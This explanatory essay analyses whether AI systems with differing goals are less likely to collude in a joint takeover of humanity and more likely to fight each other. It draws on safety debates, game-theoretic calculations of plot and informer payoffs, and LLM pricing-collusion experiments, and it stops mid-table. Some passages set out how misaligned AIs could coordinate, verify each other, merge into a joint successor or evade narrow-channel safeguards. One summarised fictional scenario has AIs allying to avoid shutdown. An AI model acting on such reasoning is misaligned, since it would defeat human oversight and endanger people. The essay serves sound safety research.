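# Do AI systems with different goals lower the risk of a joint takeover but raise the risk of conflict?

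## What is the proposed trade-off between takeover and conflict?

AI safety researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Most of their work has dealt with a single misaligned system that escapes human control, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI that does not act as an agent. But developers run many instances of each model at once, and rival developers' models increasingly interact. With many systems, two kinds of catastrophe become possible. In a coordinated takeover, several AI systems act together to remove humans from control. In an AI conflict, factions of AI systems, perhaps with human allies, fight, threaten or sabotage each other, and end up worse off than they would have been under a settlement available to them.

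The proposed trade-off is that AI systems with different goals find it harder to act together against humans but are more likely to fight among themselves. If both claims are true, making AI systems' goals more varied lowers the risk of a joint takeover and raises the risk of conflict, so the total danger to humanity could go up or down.

Suppose a developer releases a thousand copies of one misaligned model, and every copy wants the world to end up in the same state. A copy that helps another seize a data centre advances its own goal. The copies don't need to agree on how to divide what they gain, and each can guess what the others will do by working out what it would do itself. People would face something close to a single opponent, but the copies would be unlikely to fight each other. Now suppose there are instead ten misaligned models with unrelated goals. To plot together, they need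 a deal about who gets what afterwards, and any of them might break the deal or expose the plot. This makes a joint takeover harder, which is good for people, but if the models are powerful and fail to reach a deal, they could start attacking each other and harm people caught in the conflict.

Some people have publicly argued for the hopeful half of the trade-off, that AI systems with different goals are less likely to take over together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records two speakers who reason that defensive AI systems will be at least as smart as any attacking one, so advanced AIs will keep each other from dominating humanity. King's College London's *researchers argue for diversity over control in ai development* describes a similar proposal, in which no single system may dominate and agents with partial allegiance to different human values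 check each other's extremes. To test the idea, the researchers gave AI systems different roles (some put human welfare first, some the environment, and some had no particular values) and pressed them with provocative ethical questions. This measures how far a model's stated position moves under pressure. It provides little evidence about whether systems with different goals would refuse to plot together, or whether they would come into conflict, since the conversations gave them nothing to fight over.

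### Hubinger's argument from similarity

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote about takeoff, the period in which AI systems grow from limited tools into something far more capable than people. He thought that people usually argued about its speed and paid too little attention to how similar the systems would be to one another. He expected a homogeneous population, meaning systems that are copies or near-copies of each other.

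Hubinger argued that training an advanced model takes vastly more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Adapting those copies to new jobs is also much cheaper than training again. Because training is so expensive, most other organisations would buy or license the model. A few would insist on their own, such as a state that worries about relying on another state's AI, but they would stick closely to the method that had already worked because a failed training run costs so much. Developers would then use the first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would tend to inherit whatever alignment or misalignment the first ones had. Reckless developers would eventually enter once training became cheaper, but by then the leading systems would be far ahead of anything they could build. The argument doesn't require a single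 company or a sudden leap. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow and involve many organisations, all building basically the same thing.

Part of the forecast now looks wrong, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each train their own models instead of licensing one. The part about copied recipes has been more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, notes that the major developers all train on large portions of the public internet, use the same broad type of network, the transformer, and fine-tune their models on human feedback in ways that may give them similar habits.

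Hubinger argued that similarity between AI systems would make a joint takeover easier but failures of bargaining unlikely. Systems that share a structure, or even the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), should find it very easy to coordinate. If they are misaligned, they could all wait for the best moment and turn on humans together, perhaps with no earlier failed attempt to serve as a warning, although others dispute that there would be no warning. He thought most of the bargaining risk would come from a coalition of humans and aligned AI facing a misaligned AI. Similar systems would not produce that situation, because either roughly all of them would be aligned or roughly none would. Groups of humans with loyal AI assistants would still have to bargain with each other, but Hubinger worried less about that because he did not expect people to carry out crazy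 threats to the extent that a misaligned AI might.

The proposed trade-off reverses an argument about similar systems. If similarity makes coordination easy and bargaining failures rare, then difference should make coordination harder and bargaining failures more common. This does not follow from the premises, because dissimilar systems may also coordinate easily by some other route. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the possibility that superintelligent systems with different goals might cooperate more easily than humans do, thanks to fast communication, tools for inspecting each other's inner workings, or better decision theory.

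### Similar in what?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hubinger that calling AI systems "homogeneous" means little unless one specifies what they have in common. He guessed that AI systems would share algorithms but differ in the data developers use to fine-tune them for particular tasks. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, systems with the same algorithm can still have different goals. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning only directs it to a task and doesn't change its underlying goals.

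Shah also thought that the argument proved too much, because humans are structurally very similar and still fail to coordinate and strike bargains. Even identical systems could conflict if they had indexical preferences, meaning preferences that refer to whoever holds them ("*I* should get the money"). Hubinger granted that AI systems would probably have some indexical preferences, at least where they serve users who have them, but he expected the systems to be much more alike than humans are, and copies to cooperate well even over these preferences. The human comparison still seriously weakens the broad version of the claim, since brothers who are alike in most ways can fight over an inheritance they both want.

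Participants in the same exchange also disagreed about whether misaligned models would have similar goals. One guessed that when training fails to instil the intended goal, the model ends up with a more or less random one, so two misaligned models would seldom share a goal. Hubinger instead expected failed training to produce simpler stand-ins for the intended goal, and similar training to produce much the same stand-ins each time. If he is right, ten misaligned models from ten developers could resemble the thousand copies more than they resemble ten models with unrelated goals, and their variety would give less protection against a joint takeover than it seems to.

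So anyone who calls a population heterogeneous needs to say how its members differ. At least four kinds of difference matter for the trade-off.

Final goals are what a system wants as ends in themselves. Two systems whose final goals describe the same state of the world are on the same side, wherever they run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats collusion among instances of one system, or between a system and its improved successors, as a particularly important case. It considers such collusion likely if they all share the same goals by construction. A lineage, the series of models that one developer builds from a shared training recipe, remains on the same side only if its goals persist through each round of changes.

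Self-regarding goals are the indexical preferences in Shah's objection. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by distinguishing symmetric goals from identical ones. Two agents have symmetric goals if each wants a prize only one can win, and identical goals if they are on a team that wins or loses the prize together. A thousand copies of a model that cares only about its own reward on its current task would therefore have separate interests, even though their weights were the same. The opening example works only because its copies all want the same state of the world, and the outcome would be quite different if each wanted computing power for itself.

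AI systems can also differ in their reasoning and beliefs, including how they draw conclusions, what they expect of others, and which conventions they follow. Knowing who developed each system is a poor guide to these differences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. These correlations probably overstate how similarly the models think, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the models reasoned independently.

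Studies of what models write face a similar difficulty. A 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind" argued that different models converge on near-identical answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which makes almost any set of models look alike. A fairer baseline is answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The original paper's pairs still cross the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as that baseline, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent shared thinking comes from answering the same question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models seem to agree too much can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models compared, so claims about similarity need to specify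 these as well as Shah's "in what".

The last kind of difference is in whom the AI systems serve. Alignment does not remove this difference and may introduce it, because an AI system that faithfully serves its user takes on that user's conflicts. Hammond and colleagues say that aligning AI agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' own interests diverge. Someone in the 2020 exchange compared rival AI systems to the fighter aircraft of the Second World War, whose designs were broadly very similar. The comparison supports Hubinger on design, but Spitfires and Messerschmitts still fought on opposing sides.

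AI systems that reason alike can have different goals, as when two copies of one model negotiate for different companies. Systems can also share a goal but reason differently, so two models from different developers directing traffic at the same accident may act in incompatible ways.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways groups of AI systems can fail into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

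Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. The researchers demonstrated it by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Before fine-tuning, pairs of models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterwards they failed in 31 (77.5%), although both models still had the goal of letting the ambulance through. The models had no chance to agree on a side first. Communication mostly solves the problem, since one agent can announce its plan and the others have no reason not to follow. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems become more capable.

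They use "conflict" to mean a failure among agents whose goals differ but are not wholly opposed. A failure is any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so the term covers lawsuits and overfished lakes as well as wars. The trade-off concerns AI conflict that is violent or coercive.

Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when people would rather they did not. For example, firms may secretly agree to keep prices high. A coordinated AI takeover would be collusion on the largest scale, harming humanity instead of a group of customers. Unlike miscoordination, both conflict and collusion may get worse as AI systems become more capable.

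The claim is therefore that AI systems with different goals would collude less, which lowers the risk of takeover, but conflict more. The part about conflict is partly true by definition, because Hammond and colleagues count any failure between agents with strictly identical goals as miscoordination rather than conflict. It remains open whether fighting increases as goals move further apart, and how much of it would be destructive. Miscoordination belongs to neither part of the claim but could affect both risks, since mismatched conventions could spoil a plot against humans or a truce between AI systems.

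### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Both halves of the trade-off concern cooperation between parties that might do better by cheating, and the standard model of this is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who must each confess or stay silent, to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

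In the version below, two AI systems, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls 4 the temptation, 3 the reward, 2 the punishment and 1 the sucker's payoff. By defecting, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if B defects. So A does better to defect whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both defect and get 2, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

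Whether people should hope that AI systems cooperate depends on what the moves stand for. If "cooperate" means keeping a secret pact against humans and "defect" means betraying the partner, people should hope for defection. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes misaligned superintelligent systems as facing this choice, and argues that they would arrive at the pact. If "cooperate" instead means respecting a truce and "defect" means a surprise attack, people who live within range of the attack should hope for cooperation. The trade-off, in its simplest form, is that anything that reliably moves AI systems towards the top left corner makes both the pact and the truce easier to keep.

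Similarity can lead two agents to cooperate in two ways. The first is through identical goals, which remove the dilemma. If A cares about exactly what B cares about, a gain for B at A's expense is no loss to A, so neither is tempted to exploit the other. The second is through shared reasoning, which can work even when goals conflict. An agent facing a near-copy of itself may reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so the realistic outcomes are 3, 3 and 2, 2, and it should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The underlying theory is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. Hammond and colleagues list such reasoning among the research directions for reducing conflict, but it would work equally well to keep AI systems cooperating in a conspiracy.

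The table leaves out that real adversaries can talk, make threats, sign treaties and face each other again. It also leaves out hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce, which often lead to wars between humans.

### A hypothesis about future systems

AI systems have never attempted a coordinated takeover or gone to war with each other, so there are no cases to count. Formal theory does not yet answer the question either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves its results for one human and one artificial general intelligence. For several agents, it only conjectures that some conflict is unavoidable if even one has an incentive to confront the others, because the first to strike forces everyone else to react. This conjecture does not depend on how far the agents' goals diverge, so it would cover both ten copies that each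 want resources for themselves and ten models with no goals in common.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from games among current language models, the biology of kinship and the record of human wars, and none of the participants in these cases could have taken control from humanity.

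## Would AI systems with different goals find it harder to act together against humans?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case that AI systems with different goals would find it harder to act together against humans. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates an argument from his 2019 technical report, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. He has in mind systems that answer questions. People might ask one system for a plan and another to find flaws in the plan, and the danger is that both give deceptive answers that support each other.

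Drexler lists six conditions that would make it easy for AI systems to collude, and six opposite conditions that would make it hard.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| the plot survives if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems share a history and goals | they have different histories and opposed goals |
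| any system can talk to any other | messages pass through a few narrow channels |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's moves | each decides once and sees little |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Only the third row is about goals. Two AIs that share no goals but talk freely and interact every day would still meet most of the conditions for easy collusion. So even on Drexler's account, different goals alone would give people little protection.

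Drexler also wants the systems' goals to be opposed, which is a stronger condition than being different. He recommends having several systems compete to propose plans while others look for flaws in them as critics, auditors and testers. One honest critic could ruin a deception that all the others support. Each system gets only the information its task requires and handles each question separately, so it can't stay silent on one question in return for a favour on a later one. Drexler thinks developers would want most of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent criticism produce better answers.

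In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that collusion requires a shared improper goal, and that systems doing limited tasks with a budget and a deadline have no reason to acquire one. A system that only wants to finish checking a bridge design gains nothing from a world without humans. Such limited goals would protect people better than any difference in goals, but the argument assumes that the systems have the goals their developers intended. A misaligned critic may want something unrelated to finding flaws. If the planner and the critic are copies of one misaligned model, they could have opposed jobs and identical final goals, as Hubinger's view of fine-tuning would predict. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* points out that Drexler also says little about cases where people would want agents.

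### What a share of the takeover is worth

Some invented numbers make the incentives easier to see. Suppose that *k* AI factions are considering a joint takeover. Success is worth 100 in total, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, and the factions share the gains equally. Any faction can instead inform on the plot, which ends it and earns the informer 10. For simplicity, a failed takeover costs nothing. If nobody informs, joining is worth

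0.6 × 100 / *k* = 60/*k*.

With five factions, joining is worth 12 to each, more than informing is worth. With six, joining and informing are both worth 10. With seven, joining is worth about 8.6, so each faction does better by informing.

Copies that all want the same state of the world don't face this limit, because none of them has to give up part of the prize. Joining is worth 60 to each copy, whether there are two or a thousand.

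Assuming equal division may overstate how hard it is for factions with different goals to cooperate. If one wants control of the oceans and another wants the deserts, each could get nearly everything it cares about. The size of the prize matters even more. If a successful takeover were worth 1,000, joining would be worth 600/*k* to each faction, and informing would not be worth as much until there were 60 factions. Thane Ruthenis similarly argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that a small reward from humans today hardly matters to a system negotiating over its share of the galaxy.

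An informer also has to believe that humans will give the promised reward. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that AI systems currently have no way to deal with humans who break their side of a bargain. If a faction thinks it has an even chance of getting the reward of 10, informing is worth 5, and joining is the better choice in plots of up to eleven factions.

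So far we have assumed that every faction calculates perfectly. Now suppose that the prize is large enough for ten factions to prefer joining the plot, but that each still has a 5% chance of informing, perhaps because it has some loyalty to people or distrusts its partners. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so people would learn of the plot about 40% of the time. With thirty factions, they would learn of it almost 79% of the time.

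The risk of betrayal also makes joining less attractive. In the original five-faction plot, each member has four partners who might inform, and the probability that all four stay silent is 0.81. This lowers the value of joining from 12 to 9.8, slightly less than the reward for informing. Every faction can work this out, and any that does has a reason to inform.

The protection from having more factions depends on the factions deciding independently. If all ten always make the same choice, people learn of the plot only 5% of the time, the same as with one faction. If the ten come from three lineages and each lineage decides as a unit, people learn of it about 14% of the time. Researchers can run experiments to test whether models from different developers decide independently, but they can't tell from the number of developers.

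### Selfish agents can still keep a truce

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined the worry about collusion in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He imagined two agents that care only about their own rewards. Each day, each agent can try to steal a cookie worth 1. If the other interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. Each agent gains by stopping the other, so it seems that no cookie will ever be stolen.

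But if both steal and leave each other alone, each gets 1 a day. An agent that breaks the truce gets 2 today, one for its own cookie and one for interfering. If the other responds by guarding the cookies from then on, the thefts stop and both get nothing. Keeping the truce is therefore better for any agent that values tomorrow's reward at more than half of today's. The agents collude because they will meet again, even though they don't share a goal or care about each other. Christiano considered ruling out repeated meetings, then binding promises, then communication, and found that clever enough agents might still coordinate by reasoning about each other's reasoning.

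He nevertheless doubted that collusion was a general problem, because of how developers train AI systems. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes a network in small steps to improve its score on the inputs it actually receives. For well-behaved problems, a theorem guarantees that over many rounds the network does nearly as well on those inputs as any fixed alternative would have. A network that let the other agent steal a cookie would score worse than one that intervened, so training would push it towards intervening, regardless of the effect on its future opportunities. Christiano acknowledged that real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and he worried that training might accidentally produce a system that does its own long-term planning.

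He limited his optimism to systems that optimise each action for its immediate result. He wrote that people who combine several agents with conflicting long-term aims shouldn't count on them to do anything except pursue some combination of those aims. This exception covers much more of AI development now than it did in 2015. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on building general-purpose agents that plan and pursue goals, and note that some corporations envision deploying billions of them. They argue that nobody has to program such agents to collude, because colluding is rational if two AIs can achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense. That is true, but whether working together is easier depends on everything in the worked example, including how many partners there are and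 whether they can trust each other.

### Yudkowsky's objection to Drexler

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks many equally powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate well enough to function as a single AI, according to *cooperation with and between agis* (2022). They could respect checks and balances among themselves while nothing restrained how they treated humans.

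He told Drexler he thought it was hubris to imagine that people could get twenty systems far smarter than themselves to betray each other if the systems could all do better by cooperating. The systems wouldn't need similar goals to cooperate, only goals that were not exact opposites.

Other participants in the discussion debated this last point. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome, including being shut down by humans, at 0. If they overthrow the humans together and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, far better than being shut down. Now suppose each counts the other's victory as a loss of 1. The coin toss is then worth 0 on average, the same as both being shut down, so they have no reason to plot together. AIs with unrelated goals therefore still have plenty to gain from a joint takeover, and only strongly opposed goals remove that gain.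 This is a problem for using opposition as a safeguard, because two powerful AIs that each regard the other's success as a disaster would also have the least to gain from peace.

Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach to safety would take something close to a theorem, not general remarks about what smart entities would do. He asked those who thought collusion was inevitable to state their assumptions. Christiano had asked for the same thing in 2015, and Drexler wrote seven years later that he still hadn't seen it done. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences surely includes a traitor, but he wanted to know what current training methods would produce. He could believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that people could use them to stop the stronger systems that would follow within months.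 Drexler thought people could do this by having the weaker systems design and test defences before the stronger ones arrived.

Drexler's argument is logically stronger. He needs only to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. But the risk of takeover depends on which arrangements people actually build. Companies currently sell copies of the same model to huge numbers of customers and connect those copies to the internet, which creates the similarity and free communication that Drexler wants to avoid.

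### Could AIs with different goals trust each other?

Ruthenis goes some way towards supplying the explicit assumptions, by describing several ways in which mutually misaligned AIs might come to cooperate.

One argument is that AI systems with different goals could still act together because good reasoners become more alike. Bad reasoners make different mistakes, but some action is best for any situation and set of goals, so systems should converge on the same methods for finding it as their reasoning improves. Two superintelligences could then predict each other well, and each might treat its own decision as a guide to the other's, as near-copies can in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could cooperate this way without communicating, and humans would be left out because they don't reason in the same way.

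This argument requires the AIs to reason very similarly. Predicting each other isn't enough, since two rival firms may predict each other's price cuts perfectly and still cut their prices. Each AI has to think that the other will probably make the *same* choice it does. If we treat the payoffs in the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma table as amounts instead of ranks, and the other system matches A's choice with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from cooperating and 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above three quarters, and only for a system that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

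AI systems with different goals could still make the same decision about whether to act together against humans, but differences in their circumstances could prevent this. A faction that expects a small share of the gains, or a generous reward from humans, faces a different decision from its partners, so even perfect reasoners could correctly reach opposite answers.

Ruthenis also considers AIs that inspect each other's code. If A can read B's program and confirm that B will keep its word as long as A does, then A can trust B however different their goals and reasoning are. This would work even in the diverse populations that are supposed to be safe. It would require much better tools than anyone has now, though, because a present-day model consists of billions of learned numbers that even its developer can interpret only in part. A would also need to know that B was really running the program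 A had read. People should have the advantage at first, because each developer can examine its own model as much as it likes, but rival companies don't usually let each other's AIs do so.

### Building a joint successor

Factions that trust each other enough to start a takeover still have to keep to their deal for a long time afterwards. They could avoid this problem by handing all their resources to a new AI they designed together to serve all their goals.

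The idea goes back at least to Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but their managers and employees may not serve the company's interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, gives merging as one reason to expect AIs to coordinate far more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can.

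In the simplest version, the successor tries to make

*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>

as large as possible, where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome satisfies A's and B's goals and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that A's goals receive. Whatever *w* they choose, the successor won't waste anything: it will never settle for an outcome if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other. But A wants *w* to be high and B wants it to be low, so the merger leaves them with the original argument over who gets what.

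Andrew Critch, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed that a fixed weight is not enough if A and B have different beliefs. The best machine for both of them gives more weight over time to whichever party's beliefs predict events better. A and B can each agree to this at the start, because each expects to be proved right. A difference in beliefs can therefore make a merger easier to accept. Critch's result assumes that the parties share full knowledge of their situation, which secretive rivals probably wouldn't.

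A merger needs neither similar goals nor similar reasoning, so if AIs could merge, that would undermine the protection from diversity more than anything else discussed here. But Ruthenis accepts that the AIs couldn't build their successor while humans were still in charge, and that any of them might try to tamper with it during construction. Until humans lose control, the AIs can only promise to merge, and each faction has to decide whether to inform on the others before it can know whether they will keep that promise. The factions would also have to give the new AI exactly the goals they intended, which their own developers failed to do with them. Dai noted that an AI that lets people shut it down or modify it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Dai saw this as a competitive weakness of controllable AI, but it also means that a controllable AI could not easily join such a conspiracy.

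The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which a merger happens earlier. A misaligned American AI, expecting its developer to shut it down, allies with a misaligned Chinese one. To prevent defection, they combine hundreds of thousands of their instances into one interdependent entity. Each has something the other lacks, since the American AI knows better algorithms and the Chinese one already runs its developer's research. The pair later bargain with a third AI, and a reader on the AI Futures Project site objected to this part of the story. The reader argued that to get good terms, the pair would need to prove their power, which rested on weapons they were trying to hide. Any merger that gives more weight to stronger factions would have the same problem.

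### Who gets to the negotiating table

Ruthenis thinks the alliance would form even without shared reasoning, readable code or a joint successor, because AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. In the essay's main example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. Between the tribe's meetings with either side, the two powers meet many times. They find out what the tribe has offered, make each other better offers, and divide the territory.

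A critic replied that colonial history mostly went differently, with colonisers racing and fighting each other for territory and tribes joining one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often this had left the colonised better off. The critic answered that outcomes varied widely, and that the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably partly because of the allies they chose. The example supports Ruthenis on how little the weaker party gained, but it is poor evidence that rivals with a common victim will stay at peace. Fast negotiation helps two parties find a deal they both like, but it does much less to make them keep it. In the meantime, people can offer a plotter an immediate reward, while the other plotters can offer only a share later.

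The same critic's more serious complaint was that Ruthenis assumed every AI would be completely misaligned. The critic thought some would probably share human values at least in part. These systems would have a natural reason to form a coalition with each other and with people, while only necessity would hold the fully misaligned ones together, as the critic thought it had the Axis powers in the Second World War. Partly aligned systems might even correct each other's faults. If one wanted to keep people alive but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wanted to keep them alive but increase it, they could compromise by keeping people alive and leaving that capacity unchanged. Ruthenis conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one the essay had set out to refute. When someone made a similar suggestion in the discussion of Drexler's argument, another participant still pictured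 the AIs killing everyone and dividing up the universe, though a small part of what they made of it might be something humans would like.

The chance that at least one system would side with people depends partly on whether developers tend to succeed or fail at alignment together. If ten developers each had an independent 30% chance of producing a partly aligned AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%. If Hubinger is right that either nearly all systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned, that chance would be closer to 30%.

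A single ally could reveal the plot but might not be able to stop it. Bengio and colleagues warn that friendly superintelligences would not guarantee safety, because some attacks are much easier to launch than to defend against. A new virus could spread for months while people tested and manufactured a vaccine. If an ally did fight back, humans and aligned AI would be fighting misaligned AI, which is the situation that worried Hubinger most.

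### Which assumptions decide the matter

Different goals make a joint takeover harder if the AI systems involved need each other to succeed. An AI that could take over alone would not have to share the gains or worry about a partner betraying it, so different goals among the other systems would help only if some of them could stop it. The same is true of a small group that could succeed even if every other system refused to join.

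If a takeover needs many factions, the most important question is whether they can make binding promises to each other before they act. Without such promises, each faction has to weigh an uncertain share of the gains against the risk of betrayal, and people can influence that choice by offering rewards they have a record of delivering. Most of the protection from different goals disappears if AIs can verify each other's intentions or merge safely while humans are still in control, because AIs with unrelated goals can still gain a lot by cooperating. Different goals are therefore likely to help most while AIs are dangerous in combination but still bad at proving to each other that they can be trusted, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

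Even then, additional factions make exposure more likely only if they decide independently. In the worked example, adding an eleventh faction that always copies one of the first ten leaves the chance of exposure at 40%. Splitting a bloc of three into factions that decide independently raises that chance, even if no new model joins and no system's goals change.

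## Do current models from different developers collude less?

Researchers can already test whether models from different developers act independently, and the most careful tests so far use pricing games. Several language models each run a firm and set its price each round. If all the firms keep their prices high, they all earn more at their customers' expense. A plot against humans would have the same basic structure, because the plotters would gain together at the expense of outsiders while each had a reason to defect.

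The firms can't send each other messages, so they can only collude tacitly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes tacit collusion as informal cooperation between firms that observe and match each other's moves. It would be a particular problem for Drexler's safeguards, since narrow channels between AI systems can't prevent collusion that doesn't require messages.

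### Measuring collusion

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market of four firms, each of which pays 1 to make a unit of its product. The competitive price, at which no firm can earn more by changing its own price while the others keep theirs, is 1.33 and gives each firm a profit of 0.08 a round. The monopoly price, which a single owner of all four firms would choose, is 2.05 and gives each firm 0.20 a round.

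If all four firms charge the monopoly price, each can gain in the short term by undercutting the others. A firm that drops its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, which is 0.14 more than before, and its rivals' profits fall to 0.08. Like Christiano's cookie thieves, the firms can keep cooperating because they will meet again. If the rivals respond by returning to the competitive price for good, the firm that undercut them earns 0.12 less in every later round than it did at the monopoly price. After two of those rounds, it has lost more than it gained.

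The collusion index measures how far the firms have moved from competitive profits towards monopoly profits:

collusion index = (average profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08).

An average profit of 0.14 gives an index of 0.5. Low values need care because firms also earn little when their prices are so high that customers stop buying. An index below zero can therefore mean that customers are doing very badly.

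### Patience, information and size

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, the percentage by which prices rose above the competitive level. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. The researchers first confirmed that the model could find both the competitive and the monopoly price to within 5%, so that they wouldn't mistake calculation errors for competition. They then varied the sellers' patience (how far ahead they were instructed to plan), access to rivals' past prices, size and number.

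| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient | 22% |
| one patient, one impatient | 10% |
| two impatient | about 0% |
| one with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| one large model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| three patient | 36% |
| four patient | 11% |
| five patient | 3% |

Theory predicts that impatient sellers will collude less, because they care too little about future profits to give up a quick gain. It predicts the same for sellers that can't see their rivals' prices, because they can't tell when a rival has undercut them and so can't credibly threaten to respond.

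In Keppo and colleagues' results, pairing a patient seller with an impatient one seems to have weakened collusion because one seller was impatient, with little sign that the difference in time horizons had any further effect. Two patient sellers raised prices by 22%, and two impatient ones did not raise them. If their tendencies averaged out, a market with one of each would raise prices by about 11%, and the actual increase was 10%. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the difference itself disrupts collusion, but averaging is a simpler explanation that fits their figures.

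Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly reduced collusion, although the two took much longer to settle. Keppo and colleagues found that the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Sellers who can't talk to each other have to settle on one of many possible high prices, which is easier if the same seller always goes first. A difference in ability can therefore help a group collude.

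A much bigger difference between the systems did prevent lasting collusion. When the researchers paired a language model with a Q-learning program, a simple system that learns by trial and error which prices are profitable, prices rose by only 2% to 8%. The language model tried to establish a pattern of cooperative pricing, which the program could not interpret. Future AI systems from rival developers will probably resemble two language models more than this pair, so the result is only somewhat reassuring.

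The number of sellers mattered more than most of the differences between them. The rise to 36% with three sellers is odd, but adding sellers usually lowers the competitive price, so part of the rise may come from using that price as the baseline. With five sellers, sustained collusion never developed, which fits the previous section's calculation that each extra partner makes a plot less attractive. The five sellers were also instances of one model with the same instructions, which supposedly makes collusion easy. They failed to sustain it because each wanted profit for its own firm. Hammond and colleagues would call these goals symmetric but not identical.

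### Four developers' models in one market

Keppo and colleagues built most of their sellers from one developer's model. Lee instead used the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, each from a different developer, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee told the models to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. The study covered 11 kinds of market: four in which all the firms used the same model, six in which two firms used one model and two used another, and one in which each firm used a different model. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the outcome over the last 50.

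When all four firms used the same model, the collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The negative index for GPT does not indicate competition, because the GPT firms' average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and it kept drifting until the end.

The table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it. If mixing models reduced collusion, the first number in each row would be lower than the second.

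| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of their same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
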